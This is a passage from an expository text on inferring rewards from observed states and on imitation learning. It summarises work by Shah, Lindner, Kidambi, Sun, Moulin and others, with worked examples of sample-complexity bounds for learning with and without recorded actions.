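A robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would usually do nothing. The method assumes that Alice has already arranged the room to suit herself, so the inferred reward tends to be highest for the room as it is. In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". He also argues that a final state is particularly useful for inferring what a robot should leave alone, which people are likely to forget to mention.

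Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred weights to those of the instruction:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda_{\text{spec}}\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

The number $\lambda_{\text{spec}}$ sets how much weight the instruction gets. It was tuned separately for each method compared, so the results show that a suitable value exists, but not that a robot could find it alone. Putting the instruction into the prior, by centring the Gaussian on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$, worked about as well, although the assumption behind it is doubtful. Alice asks for things she hasn't already done, so her instruction will differ predictably from the reward that explains the room.

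### Tests in small grid worlds

They tested the method in five small environments with hand-written features. In the main tests, the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Environment | What the robot saw | What it inferred | Did it act as Alice wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | An intact vase in Alice's way | Broken vases are bad, carpets slightly good | Yes |
| Toy train | A train running on its track, and an intact vase | Broken trains and vases are bad, and the train's position doesn't matter | Yes |
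| Apples | Two apples in a basket that had been empty | Apples are good in baskets and bad on trees | Yes |
| Batteries | A running train, with one of two spare batteries gone | A running train is good, spare batteries are bad | Yes |
| Distant vase | An intact vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | No, it broke the vase |

Some of these inferences were wrong even where the robot behaved well. Alice's likely routes to her door went over carpets, so the robot concluded that she liked carpets. From a single state, it also couldn't tell whether she wanted to keep the train running or disliked batteries. Neither problem affected the result, but a robot that thought Alice disliked batteries might throw them away in another house.

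Shah and colleagues compared the method with two penalties that discourage a robot from changing things. One penalises any departure from the observed features. It protected both vases, but the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The other penalises changes that put states out of reach, and it protected both vases and the train. Neither penalty led the robot to pick apples, or to use a battery when the instruction mentioned only the purple door, because these tasks require the robot to know which changes Alice wants.

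The results with the distant vase depended on whether the robot was given Alice's starting position. When it was told that she had started in the far corner, it correctly inferred that she had no reason to go near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences. When it assumed that she could have started anywhere, it included pasts in which the vase was in her way, inferred that she had avoided it, and went round it. The robot therefore did better with less information, but only because it considered paths that Alice never took. In the other environments, not knowing the starting state mostly weakened the inferred preferences without changing the robot's behaviour. For example, some of the apples might have been in the basket from the beginning, which would mean that Alice had picked fewer and wanted them less.

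The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because many goals could explain the few steps she took. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that Alice was avoiding it. But it gets worse at learning what to do. For example, if Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, the robot concludes that she can't have wanted apples much. With the batteries, the robot had to suppose that Alice waited until the 98th step to supply one, which no reward explains well. In these tests, a robot that assumed the wrong length of time did, at worst, about as well as if it had followed the instruction alone.

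Shah and colleagues are less confident about real homes, where people make long plans, because the model treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan. If the robot arrives the evening before she goes on holiday, it may wrongly infer that she likes having suitcases in the hall.

### Simulating the past with neural networks

Dynamic programming works only if the computer can list every state. Lindner and colleagues replace the full sum with a sample of likely pasts, which neural networks generate backwards from the observed state. One network predicts the action that led to the present state, and another predicts the state before it. The algorithm repeats this for a few steps, then runs forward from the earliest state using the current policy estimate. It raises the reward for features more common in the backward runs and lowers it for those more common in the forward runs.

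The networks learn from random movements and the algorithm's own trials, without human demonstrations. The algorithm still needs a simulator for the forward runs. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting reward and policy didn't work in the original simulator.

Another network supplies the features by learning to describe each state with 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. Lindner and colleagues trained it separately because you can't tell from a single state which features matter. If the reward could take any form, the algorithm might assign a reward of one to the observed state and zero to all others.

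They tested the algorithm on three simulated bodies: a pendulum to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. An expert first learned each task from the true reward, and the algorithm then received one, ten or 50 states from the expert's runs. The last column shows scores for a much simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards the agent for having features like those of the observed state. All scores except the expert's are averages over three training runs.

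| Task | Expert | One state | Ten states | 50 states | Similarity to one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 339 | 6 |
| Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,078 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 7,588 | 12,443 |
| Hopper, move forwards | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 1,667 | 2,537 |

The pendulum's average of 303 has a standard error of 299. With three runs and no negative scores, this means one run balanced the pendulum well and the other two failed almost completely. The hopper's scores come from a version of the task in which a fall lowers the score but doesn't end the run. When a fall ended the run, the algorithm scored only 68 from one state.

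The cheetah's scores are weak evidence for the value of simulating the past, since the simpler method did much better at running backwards. The recorded states include the speeds of the joints as well as their positions, so one state already shows that the cheetah is running, and in which direction. Recorded actions were not enough to make up for having so little data. Lindner and colleagues gave GAIL, an established imitation method, the expert's action and next state along with each observed state. GAIL balanced the pendulum perfectly, but from one such transition its cheetah scored below zero in both directions.

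Simulating the past mattered more for less familiar skills. From a single state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned to balance and move slowly forward, although it sometimes fell. The low joint speeds in that state showed that the cheetah wasn't in the middle of a flip. A single state from a leap was less informative, since many different jumps pass through similar positions in the air. With one state the cheetah hopped erratically, and with 50 it jumped much like the original. The simpler method produced behavior that resembled neither skill. Lindner and colleagues judged these resemblances from videos, because an attempt to measure them was inconclusive.

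When the grid-world tests were repeated with the original features, the algorithm behaved as the exact method had, but the simpler method failed several of them. In one, it inferred from the one remaining battery that the robot should not use it, even though the past showed that Alice had used the other battery to keep the train running.

For the balancing skill, the learned policy was better than the learned reward. When Lindner and colleagues trained a new policy thoroughly on that reward, the cheetah tended to fall or flip forwards. The reward could therefore guide a little training, but it didn't describe balancing accurately. The simulated pasts were also short, at most ten steps. Results were worse with up to 30 steps, probably because errors accumulate with each backward guess.

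### Catching someone on the way

A snapshot can also show a person partway to her goal. Chandra, Chen and colleagues study how people guess the goal from such a snapshot in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023). Their model is given the dynamics and the possible goals, but not where the person started. It assumes that the snapshot was equally likely to be taken at any point on her path. Suppose she would pass the observed spot on a five-step path to one goal or a 20-step path to another. If the two paths are otherwise equally likely, the snapshot favours the first goal by four to one, because she would spend a larger share of that path at the observed spot.

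Lopez-Brau and colleagues had earlier simulated complete paths and discarded those that missed the observed spot. Even on a seven-by-seven grid, this took more than 300,000 simulated paths for each goal. Chandra and colleagues instead start at the observed spot and trace paths backwards and forwards from it, correcting for sampling some pasts more often than others. They get comparable results with ten samples per goal. In one of their puzzles, a person stands beside a green key, and the model infers that she wants a blue gem behind the door that the key opens. Its inferences agreed well with people's in three experiments. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret a snapshot, though people's guesses may be wrong.

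## How many expert demonstrations are needed

An observer with a single snapshot has to rely heavily on assumptions. More demonstrations reduce that reliance, and theorems from imitation learning give an idea of how many are needed. However, these theorems are about matching the demonstrator's performance rather than identifying her reward. They address how many demonstrations a robot needs to find a policy whose expected total reward, under her reward function, is at most $\varepsilon$ below hers. A robot can do this without knowing what she wants. In the original hall, for example, the kitchen, crossing and myopic rewards all lead to the same behaviour, so a robot that copies it does as well as she does under any of the three. The literature calls the demonstrator an expert, although her policy need not be the best one.

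### With recorded actions

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same state, so one visit to a state shows the robot what to do there. The robot can go wrong only in states where it has never seen her. Suppose she enters a room in a share $p$ of her recordings, and a wrong action there loses the whole reward, set at 1. The room is missing from all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the robot's expected loss is at most $p(1-p)^n$. This bound is largest when $p$ is about $1/n$, where it is about $0.37/n$. It stays small because a room she enters often soon appears in the recordings, while one she rarely enters adds little to the expected loss. The number of recordings needed to keep the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon$.

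Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove a general version for tasks with $|S|$ states and $H$ steps, each worth at most one unit of reward. With $N$ recordings, behaviour cloning loses at most on the order of $|S|H^2/N$ on average. Unless the dynamics are known, no method can guarantee a better order, even if it can consult the expert during practice. They allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step, so what she does in the kitchen in minute three shows nothing about what she would do there in minute seven. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the bound falls by a factor of $H$ if she follows the same rule throughout. Knowing the dynamics also helps with long tasks, reducing the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues by a factor of at least $\sqrt{H}$, but the number of recordings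 needed still grows as $1/\varepsilon$.

If the expert chooses at random, one visit no longer reveals her policy. The robot has to estimate probabilities, and the error in an estimated probability shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Foster and colleagues prove that the loss can shrink just as slowly, so the number of recordings grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their method needs a number of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{R}{\varepsilon},$$

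ignoring logarithms and the number of candidate policies. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect her total. If $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, both terms equal 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A soft-optimal person with a low temperature rarely makes a costly choice, so she may need to give hardly more demonstrations than a deterministic expert.

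When the states are few enough to count, however, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks almost as fast as $1/N$ even if the expert is random. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin to choose between two rooms, and only one of them has a reward. After 100 recordings, a robot that copies the observed frequencies may well choose the rewarded room 45% or 55% of the time. The gains and losses cancel when averaged over many robots, but any one robot can easily end up five percentage points worse off than the expert. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ result of Foster and colleagues concerns the risk to a single robot.

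### A boat between two bays

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) proves that a robot that sees only states can need on the order of $W^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ states, even if the expert is deterministic and the robot knows the dynamics. Unlimited practice therefore wouldn't help. Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective number of steps in the task, and $W$ sets the scale of the reward. In the proof, $W$ is the reward for one step in the better of two states, so the total reward is at most $WH$.

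We can picture the two states as a north bay and a south bay, with a boat that drifts between them. Each minute, the boat has an 11.1% chance of drifting into the other bay. The only action that has any effect is dropping a small anchor in the north bay, which lowers the chance of drifting out to 10.5%. The boat is equally likely to start in either bay, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so $H = 10$.

One sailor gets a reward of 0.1 for each minute in the north bay and nothing in the south, so she always drops the anchor. Another gets the same reward for the south bay and never drops it. The first sailor spends 51% of her discounted time in the north bay, and the second spends 50% of hers there. A robot has to sail for one of them, but it doesn't know which bay she prefers, and the anchor is too small to show up in pictures. If it guesses wrong, it spends one percentage point less of its discounted time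 in her preferred bay than she would, and loses 0.01 of a possible total reward of 1.

The robot has photographs of the boat taken at random moments. It can calculate the share that show the north bay and guess that the sailor likes that bay if the share is above 50.5%.

| Photographs | Standard error of the share | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 16% |
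| 40,000 | 0.25 points | 2% |

If the robot could see the anchor, a single look at the boat in the north bay would be enough.

Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ therefore takes about 100 recordings with actions, or 10,000 observed states without them. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the first number and quadruples the second. Neither number is a practical estimate. The constant in the proof by Moulin and colleagues is about 1/4,256, so at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the theorem rules out only datasets of one or two observed states. For recordings with actions, the formula by Foster and colleagues overestimates instead. Even with only two candidate policies, it requires about 3,500 recordings to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 with 95% probability.

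### Film instead of photographs

An action-free demonstration preserves the order of the states, while photographs taken at random moments don't. Moulin and colleagues prove their bound for isolated states and don't consider sequences, but we can work out what a film of the boat would add. It would show how often a boat in the north bay is still there a minute later, which is 89.5% of the time with the anchor and 88.9% without. The robot has both figures, but the boat usually stays either way, so no single move reveals the anchor.

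To match the precision of 10,000 photographs, the robot needs about 9,200 filmed minutes that begin with the boat in the north bay. If each film shows the boat for ten minutes on average, that takes roughly 2,000 films. Independent photographs would require 10,000 separate trips, so filming reduces the number of trips by a factor of about five. But halving the anchor's effect would still quadruple the number of films needed, so that number still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

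The theorem also covers $\gamma = 0.5$, where film does close the gap, though photographs are as uninformative as before. A boat without an anchor now always changes bays, while an anchored boat stays in the north bay 5.9% of the time if we again set the loss from a wrong guess at 0.01. Seeing the boat stay for a single minute is therefore enough to prove that the sailor dropped the anchor. This takes 34 films on average, and the number grows only as $1/\varepsilon$.

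The number of films needed depends on whether the expert's action changes which states can come next or only how likely they are. In a deterministic environment, each move in a film shows the result the expert chose. If the reward depends only on states, a robot that knows the dynamics can copy her by taking any action with the same result. It then goes wrong only in states missing from the films, as it would with recorded actions, so the number of films needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$. If the expert is also deterministic and every film starts in the same state, one film is enough.

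### Experts who act at random

When the expert acts randomly, as a soft-optimal person does, the number of recordings needed can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ even if they include actions. The number needed from film may then grow at the same rate and be larger only by a constant factor. In the earlier example with a camera on the doorway, the person walks in 60% of her minutes in the hall, and half of her walks end in the doorway. An observer with only the film estimates how often she walks by doubling the share of minutes that end in the doorway. At any precision, this takes 3.5 times as many minutes as counting her walks directly.

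In a small environment, however, the number of demonstrations needed for a low average loss still grows differently with and without recorded actions. Suppose the sailor who likes the north bay forgets the anchor in one minute out of a hundred. With recorded actions, the robot can copy that frequency, and its errors nearly cancel. With 100 photographs, the north bay may appear in 45 or 56 of them, but every policy produces a share between 50% and 51%, so the robot has to settle for one of those extremes. Because the sailor is already close to the best policy, the robot's errors can lose a lot of reward but gain almost none.

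### Methods that match the expert's states

Moulin and colleagues also give an algorithm whose need for expert data matches their lower bound. It alternates between changing a guessed reward so that the expert's states score higher than the robot's, and changing the robot's policy to earn more under that guess. After enough rounds, the expert can't score much higher than the robot under any reward in the allowed set, including the true one. The robot also has to practise, because the algorithm doesn't start with the dynamics. The guessed reward keeps changing and is used only to train the policy, so it isn't an estimate of what the expert wants.

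In this bound, $W$ is an upper limit on the square root of the sum of the squared reward weights. If each of 100 states has its own weight of up to 1, $W$ can be as large as 10. The bound can therefore depend on the number of states through the factor $W^2$.

Kidambi and colleagues have a similar bound for costs that depend on states or transitions. The part of the loss that comes from having only $N$ expert samples is at most of the order of

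$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(TH|\mathcal{F}|)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate cost functions and $T$ the number of rounds of practice. Solving for $N$ again gives $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, times a logarithm. Going from a thousand candidate costs to a million only doubles $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$.

In simulations, a few demonstrations without actions were often enough to roughly match the expert's score. With ten demonstrations of a one-legged hopper, the robot averaged 111% of the expert's score, and with 40 it averaged 116%. For a two-legged walker, the average was 97.5% with ten demonstrations and 94% with 50. The extra demonstrations mainly made the results more consistent. For the walker, the standard deviation fell from 12 to about 4 percentage points. These simulated bodies move deterministically, without the kind of randomness that makes the boat's anchor hard to detect.

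Matching the expert's states can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations even when the robot has her actions. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a method that uses demonstrations with actions and alternates between guessing a reward and planning with a learned model of the dynamics. If the expert is deterministic but the dynamics are random, the method's bound on the number of demonstrations grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, while the bound for behaviour cloning grows as $1/\varepsilon$. If the expert and the dynamics are both deterministic, both bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon$.

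Li and colleagues interpret the difference as fundamental, because cloning only has to match the expert's actions, whereas their method has to match how often the expert reaches each state, which depends partly on chance. But they are comparing two upper bounds, so a better analysis could narrow the gap. A robot can also avoid the problem by cloning if the expert's actions were recorded. This may not be possible from film alone when the dynamics are random.

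Guessing rewards has an advantage when there are few candidates, because the bound then depends on the number of possible rewards instead of the number of possible policies. With only one candidate, the robot already knows the reward and needs no demonstrations. The reward-guessing method of Li and colleagues also did better than behaviour cloning in simulations with 64 recordings. On a humanoid task, it scored 5,816, while cloning scored 343 and the expert scored 5,885. On the hopper, it scored 3,451, while cloning scored 2,857 and the expert scored 3,609. Their method could practise and cloning could not, so the comparison doesn't test how the need for demonstrations grows. It does show that cloning can do much worse on a particular task despite having the better worst-case rate.

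### Why these bounds don't apply to the reward

These theorems limit only the loss in performance, not the error in an inferred reward, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the boat's anchor has only a tenth of its original effect. A wrong guess then lowers performance by about 0.001, so a robot that is allowed to lose 0.01 needs no demonstrations. But an observer who wants to know which bay the sailor likes would need about a million photographs to be as sure as he was from 10,000 with the original anchor.

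The number of demonstrations needed grows without limit as the anchor gets weaker, and the same is true for demonstrations without actions when $\gamma = 0.9$. No fixed number of demonstrations without actions is therefore enough to recover the reward in every environment. A useful bound would have to depend on how much the expert's actions affect what happens.

If the sailor always took the best action, a record of whether she dropped anchor would reveal her favourite bay, however weak the anchor's effect. A soft-optimal sailor would drop a weak anchor slightly more often than chance if she preferred the north bay and slightly less often if she preferred the south. An observer who saw her actions would then have nearly the same problem as one who didn't.

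For a particular soft-optimal person, we can calculate how fast recorded actions reveal parts of the reward. In the first version of the hall, she walked in 50% of her minutes, ran in 10% and stayed in 40%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated difference between her rewards for walking and running has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.5\,m} + \frac{1}{0.1\,m}} = \sqrt{\frac{12}{m}}$$

after $m$ minutes in the hall. A standard error of 0.1 takes 1,200 minutes, and 0.01 takes 120,000. No amount of film of that hall would give this difference. Film is just as good as recorded actions, however, for comparing leaving with staying, since the camera shows every departure. Either record gives the log-odds of leaving with a standard error of 0.1 after about 420 minutes.

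Villin and colleagues' bound for actively chosen environments comes closer to measuring reward recovery, because it limits the loss from using the inferred reward in any of those environments. However, it requires recorded actions.

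## How much trial and error the learner needs

A robot that has the expert's actions can copy them without practising first, but one that has only video must also find out which of its own actions lead to the states it sees. Unless it already knows the dynamics, it has to learn this by trial and error, which takes time and can break things.

Practice can help even when the expert's actions are recorded. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners whose neural networks are too small to reproduce the expert's policy. Such a learner can still match her performance if it can represent how valuable each action is to her and can ask her during its own attempts what she would do. They prove that without those questions, the data needed can grow with the number of states or the complexity of the policies she might have. But if the learner can represent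 her policy, recorded actions are enough.

### Ten buttons and one door

Suppose a person tries to open a door by pressing one of ten buttons that the camera can't see. Her button opens the door 60% of the time, and each of the others opens it 50% of the time. A robot with unlimited film of her attempts learns that the door opens 60% of the time, which gives it a result to aim for but doesn't show it which button to press.

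If the robot presses each button 100 times and picks the one that opened the door most often, it identifies hers about two-thirds of the time. With 500 presses of each, or 5,000 in all, it succeeds about 99% of the time. If her button were better by only one percentage point, the robot would need about 100 times as many presses. If she always presses the same button, a single recording of which one she pressed would have made all these presses unnecessary.

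The randomness makes the search long. If her button always worked and the others never did, the robot would need at most nine presses.

### Why unlimited film is not enough

Kidambi and colleagues formalize this argument using the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", with different average payouts. The gambler can find the best arm only by playing. The gambler's regret is the total expected loss compared with playing the best arm every time.

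The bandit problem can be turned into an imitation task with a single decision among $A$ actions. Each action produces a number drawn from a normal distribution around that action's average, and this number is both the next state and the reward. The expert always takes the best action, so unlimited demonstrations without actions reveal the best average reward but not which action produces it. Any learner that could solve this task could also solve the bandit problem when the best average is known in advance.

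Knowing the best average doesn't help in the worst case. To prove this, Kidambi and colleagues consider $A$ versions of the problem. In each one, a different arm has an average payout of $\Delta$ and all the others have an average of zero, so the film looks the same in every version. For $T$ trials, they set $\Delta = \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{A/T}$, which is too small for the gambler to test every arm properly. In at least one version, the regret is then at least

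$$\tfrac{1}{16}\sqrt{AT}.$$

The average loss per trial is therefore at least $\tfrac{1}{16}\sqrt{A/T}$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes at least $A/(256\,\varepsilon^2)$ trials. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 390 trials with ten actions and 39,000 with a thousand.

The robot's regret also depends on how it explores. Over $T$ trials, regret can grow as $T^{2/3}$ if the robot sets aside some trials for random actions, but it grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ if the robot concentrates on actions that could still be the best. Ignoring constants, a million trials would give a regret of 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

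These figures include the losses the robot makes while it is learning. Someone who lets it practise in a safe place may care only about the policy it ends up with. Moulin and colleagues prove a bound for that case. Even with unlimited expert data, a robot may need on the order of

$$\frac{dH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

interactions with the environment to find a policy that loses at most $\varepsilon$. Here $H$ is the effective number of steps, and $d$ is the number of features that describe the dynamics and the reward. If every state-action pair needs its own feature, $d$ is at least the number of pairs.

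Purely offline learning, in which the robot never practises, is impossible in general when the robot has only film and doesn't know the dynamics. The proof uses two states, one better than the other. The film shows which state the expert prefers, because she spends more time there, but the robot still has to discover which action will keep it there.

Moulin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $d^3H^{9/2}\log A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds of practice. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible, but the other factors leave a lot of room for improvement. With $d = 10$ and $H = 10$, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

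### The "exponential gap"

Kidambi and colleagues compare their result with a guarantee for behaviour cloning. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N$ demonstrations that include actions, cloning loses at most on the order of $H^2\sqrt{S\ln A/N}$, so the number of demonstrations it needs grows with $\ln A$. The number of trials in the bandit problem grows with $A$. Going from ten actions to a thousand therefore triples the number of demonstrations but multiplies the number of trials by 100. They call this an exponential gap and conclude that imitation is fundamentally harder when the demonstrations don't include actions.

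But the first number is a count of the expert's demonstrations, and the second is a count of the robot's own trials. The gap disappears if we count only demonstrations, because in Kidambi and colleagues' bound for film, the amount of expert data needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of actions, as it does for cloning. If we count only trials, the gap is infinite rather than exponential, because cloning needs none.

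The bandit argument shows that no number of video demonstrations can replace trials. How much this matters depends on how difficult or dangerous the trials are. A thousand extra trials may be easier to get than one more demonstration for a robot that can practise overnight in a simulator, but they would be unacceptable for a surgical robot that can practise only on patients.

The growth with $A$ also assumes that trying one action reveals nothing about the others. This is reasonable for unlabelled buttons, but the result of a robot arm pushing with 10 newtons gives a good idea of what 11 would do. For such dynamics, Kidambi and colleagues give a guarantee that depends on the number of features instead of the number of actions.

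### Matching the film one step at a time

Sun and colleagues call their method Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning, or FAIL. It learns a separate policy for each step of a task, starting with the first. To learn the policy for step $h$, it does the following:

1. It runs the policies it has already learned for the earlier steps, so that the robot arrives at step $h$.
2. The robot takes an action at random, and the method records the state, the action and the next state. It repeats this many times.
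3. It collects the expert's states at step $h+1$ from the film.
4. It looks for a policy that would have made the robot's next states resemble the expert's.
5. It fixes that policy and moves on to the next step.

The fourth stage needs no new trials, because the method can reweight the ones it has. Suppose a robot can take the left or the right door, and the film shows the expert in the study after 80% of her first steps. The robot tries both doors equally often and finds that the left one leads to the study 90% of the time and the right one 50%. A policy that takes the left door 75% of the time would match the film, since $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. To evaluate this policy, the method weights each left-door trial by 1.5 and each right-door trial by 0.5.

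When states are images or joint positions, there are too many to compare one by one, so FAIL alternates between choosing a way to score states and changing the policy, much as Moulin and colleagues' algorithm does. After many rounds, FAIL keeps the policy with the smallest maximum difference between the robot's average score and the expert's.

The set of allowed scores can't be too large. Two photographs of the same room are almost never identical in every pixel, so some score gives one point to every image in the expert's film and none to any other image. That score would tell the robot and the expert apart even if they behaved in exactly the same way. Sun and colleagues therefore restrict the set, which can cause a different error. Their guarantee includes both:

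$$\text{loss} \le H^2\varepsilon_{\text{be}} + H^2\varepsilon,$$

after on the order of $HA/\varepsilon^2$ practice runs, times a logarithm that depends on the number of candidate policies and scores. The number of possible images doesn't appear in the bound, so the method can in principle learn from video.

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{be}}$, the inherent Bellman error, measures how well the allowed scores at successive steps fit together. For any score at one step, we can calculate its expected value when the expert acts from each state at the step before. If none of the scores allowed at that earlier step approximates this expectation well, the error can remain however much the robot practises. The error disappears if the expert takes over for one step from whatever state the robot has reached, while a camera records the state she reaches next. The guarantee then improves to $H\varepsilon$.

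To keep the second term constant as the task length $H$ grows, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as $1/H^2$, so the number of practice runs grows as $H^5$. By this bound, a task twice as long needs 32 times as many runs.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues in 2019 fitted this pattern. They compared FAIL with a version of GAIL that didn't use the expert's actions and matched the average mix of states over a whole run, ignoring their order. FAIL did better on simulated reaching tasks with 50 steps, especially when the only reward was for reaching the target. GAIL did better in some of the comparisons on a swimming task with 100 steps, which Sun and colleagues attributed to FAIL having to learn a new policy for every step.

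### What film saves

Demonstrations without actions can still greatly reduce the practice a robot needs. Sun and colleagues prove this for a family of tasks with $H$ steps, two actions and $2^H - 1$ states. A robot that learns only from rewards may need on the order of $2^H/\varepsilon^2$ runs to have a good chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. With one action-free demonstration by an optimal expert, it needs only on the order of $H$ runs.

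Such a task is like a building in which every room has two doors to new rooms, and only one of the final rooms contains a prize. With 20 levels, there are 524,288 final rooms. A robot without a film would search about 262,000 of them on average. A robot with a film tries a door and checks whether the next room is the one in the film. If it isn't, the robot starts again and takes the other door there. It can go wrong at most once on each of the first 19 levels, so it reaches the prize after at most 19 failed runs. With recorded actions, it would have no failed runs.

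Sun and colleagues designed these tasks to make the difference as large as possible. If the rooms got warmer as the robot approached the prize, and the reward included warmth, the robot could find its way without the film.

### Exploring while imitating

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MobILE, learns a single policy for all steps and reuses everything it has learned from practice. In each round, it takes four steps:

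1. The robot runs its current policy in the real environment and records its states and actions.
2. The method uses all the records so far to update a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action.
3. It gives each state-action pair a bonus $b(s,a)$, which is large where the model's predictions are uncertain.
4. It uses the model to look for a policy that matches the expert's states, and counts the bonus in the policy's favour.

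The last step solves

$$\min_\pi \max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model},\,\pi}\big[f(s) - b(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[f(s)\big].$$

Here $f$ is a possible cost function, and the maximum is reached at the one on which the robot does worst relative to the expert. The bonus reduces the penalty for leaving the expert's path in places the robot hasn't explored.

In the door example, a button the robot has never pressed has a large bonus, which encourages the robot to press it. In a small environment, the bonus shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries, so four times as many presses halve it. Eventually the bonuses become too small to matter, and the robot settles on a button that opens the door as often as the expert's does.

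The proof depends on making the bonus large enough that no policy looks worse than it is, including the expert's, which the robot doesn't know. If the robot chooses a different policy that turns out to be bad, the model must have been wrong about some of the places the robot visited. The robot now has data from those places, so it can't keep making the same mistake for long.

With few enough states to count, the best policy from $T$ rounds loses at most on the order of

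$$\frac{H^3S\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}} + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{N}},$$

ignoring other logarithms. The second term is the earlier bound for limited expert data. The first is the cost of limited practice, and its dependence on $A$ and $T$ matches the lower bound from the bandit problem. A robot can't see its true reward, so it can't tell which of its policies was the best, but the proof also covers the average over all rounds. Picking a round at random is therefore enough.

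The bound isn't a practical estimate. With two states, ten actions and ten steps, it would require about 40 million practice runs to bring its first term down to a tenth of the largest possible cost.

The 2021 experiments used five simulated control tasks, with ten demonstrations for each except swimming, which had 40. The hopper and walker results appear earlier; on the other three tasks, MobILE averaged 114% of the expert's score at balancing a pole on a cart, 101% at reaching and 125% at swimming. Scores above 100% were possible because the researchers stopped training the experts at a chosen level. With only ten demonstrations of swimming, MobILE averaged 154%, but the standard deviation was 110 percentage points.

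Kidambi and colleagues report that MobILE did better than three other methods that learned from demonstrations without actions, and at least as well as behavioural cloning and GAIL, which had the expert's actions. For this comparison they took the best policy from each of five runs, which favours methods with erratic results. Removing the exploration bonus slowed learning or kept the robot from matching the expert, as the theory suggests. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement between two neural networks worked about as well as using more.

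The dynamics in those tasks were deterministic, which suits cloning. A further test therefore added random noise to a version of the pole-balancing task and supplied 20 demonstrations. Cloning did poorly despite having the expert's actions, while MobILE still solved the task. But the other methods that practised were competitive with MobILE, including one that guessed the expert's missing actions and then cloned them. The advantage over cloning may therefore have come from practice in general rather than from MobILE's way of exploring.

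### When the learner doesn't need to practise

These lower bounds don't apply to a robot that already knows the dynamics. If it knows how often each button opens the door, it can compare those rates with what the film shows and choose a button without pressing any. An accurate simulator works just as well, because the robot can do all its trial and error there.

Earlier data with actions can also replace practice. Suppose the door's previous owner kept a log of which button he pressed each time and whether the door opened. If the log includes enough presses of the expert's button, the robot will find one that works 60% of the time and can stop looking. It doesn't matter why he pressed the buttons or how often he chose each one. But if he never pressed hers, the robot can't learn from the log that it is better than the others. Someone still had to do the trials, but the robot can use the same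 log to imitate many different experts.

An observer who wants to infer the expert's reward has to be more careful about where the data come from. A robot learns from practice what its own motors do, but the expert's choices depended on what her muscles could do. The difference may not matter for pressing a button, but it probably does for lifting a box.

A robot may also know the dynamics without recognising the states. Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, give the example of a video game played on a new, brighter monitor. The robot knows the game and the expert's policy perfectly on the old monitor, but every screen looks different on the new one. It has recordings of the expert playing on the new monitor, but they don't include her key presses, and the robot can't play on that monitor itself.

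In this case the film is enough. The robot knows how often the expert moves from each old screen to each other one, and can count the same moves between the new screens. It then looks for the pairing of old and new screens that makes the two sets of frequencies match. Zweig and Bruna prove that the amount of film needed grows only polynomially if the expert's pattern of moves is sufficiently asymmetric. If she instead passed through two corridors equally often, and both led to the same place but required different keys, the film would fit either pairing. A robot that chose the wrong one would press the wrong keys. Mistakes about screens she rarely visits do little harm.

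Zweig and Bruna prove a lower bound for the opposite case, in which the robot can play on the new monitor without limit but has no film of the expert there. They again use a reduction to a bandit problem, and show that imitation can be extremely difficult when the game is nearly symmetrical. The robot may have to play for a long time to discover a small difference between two screens, whereas the film would have shown which one the expert prefers.
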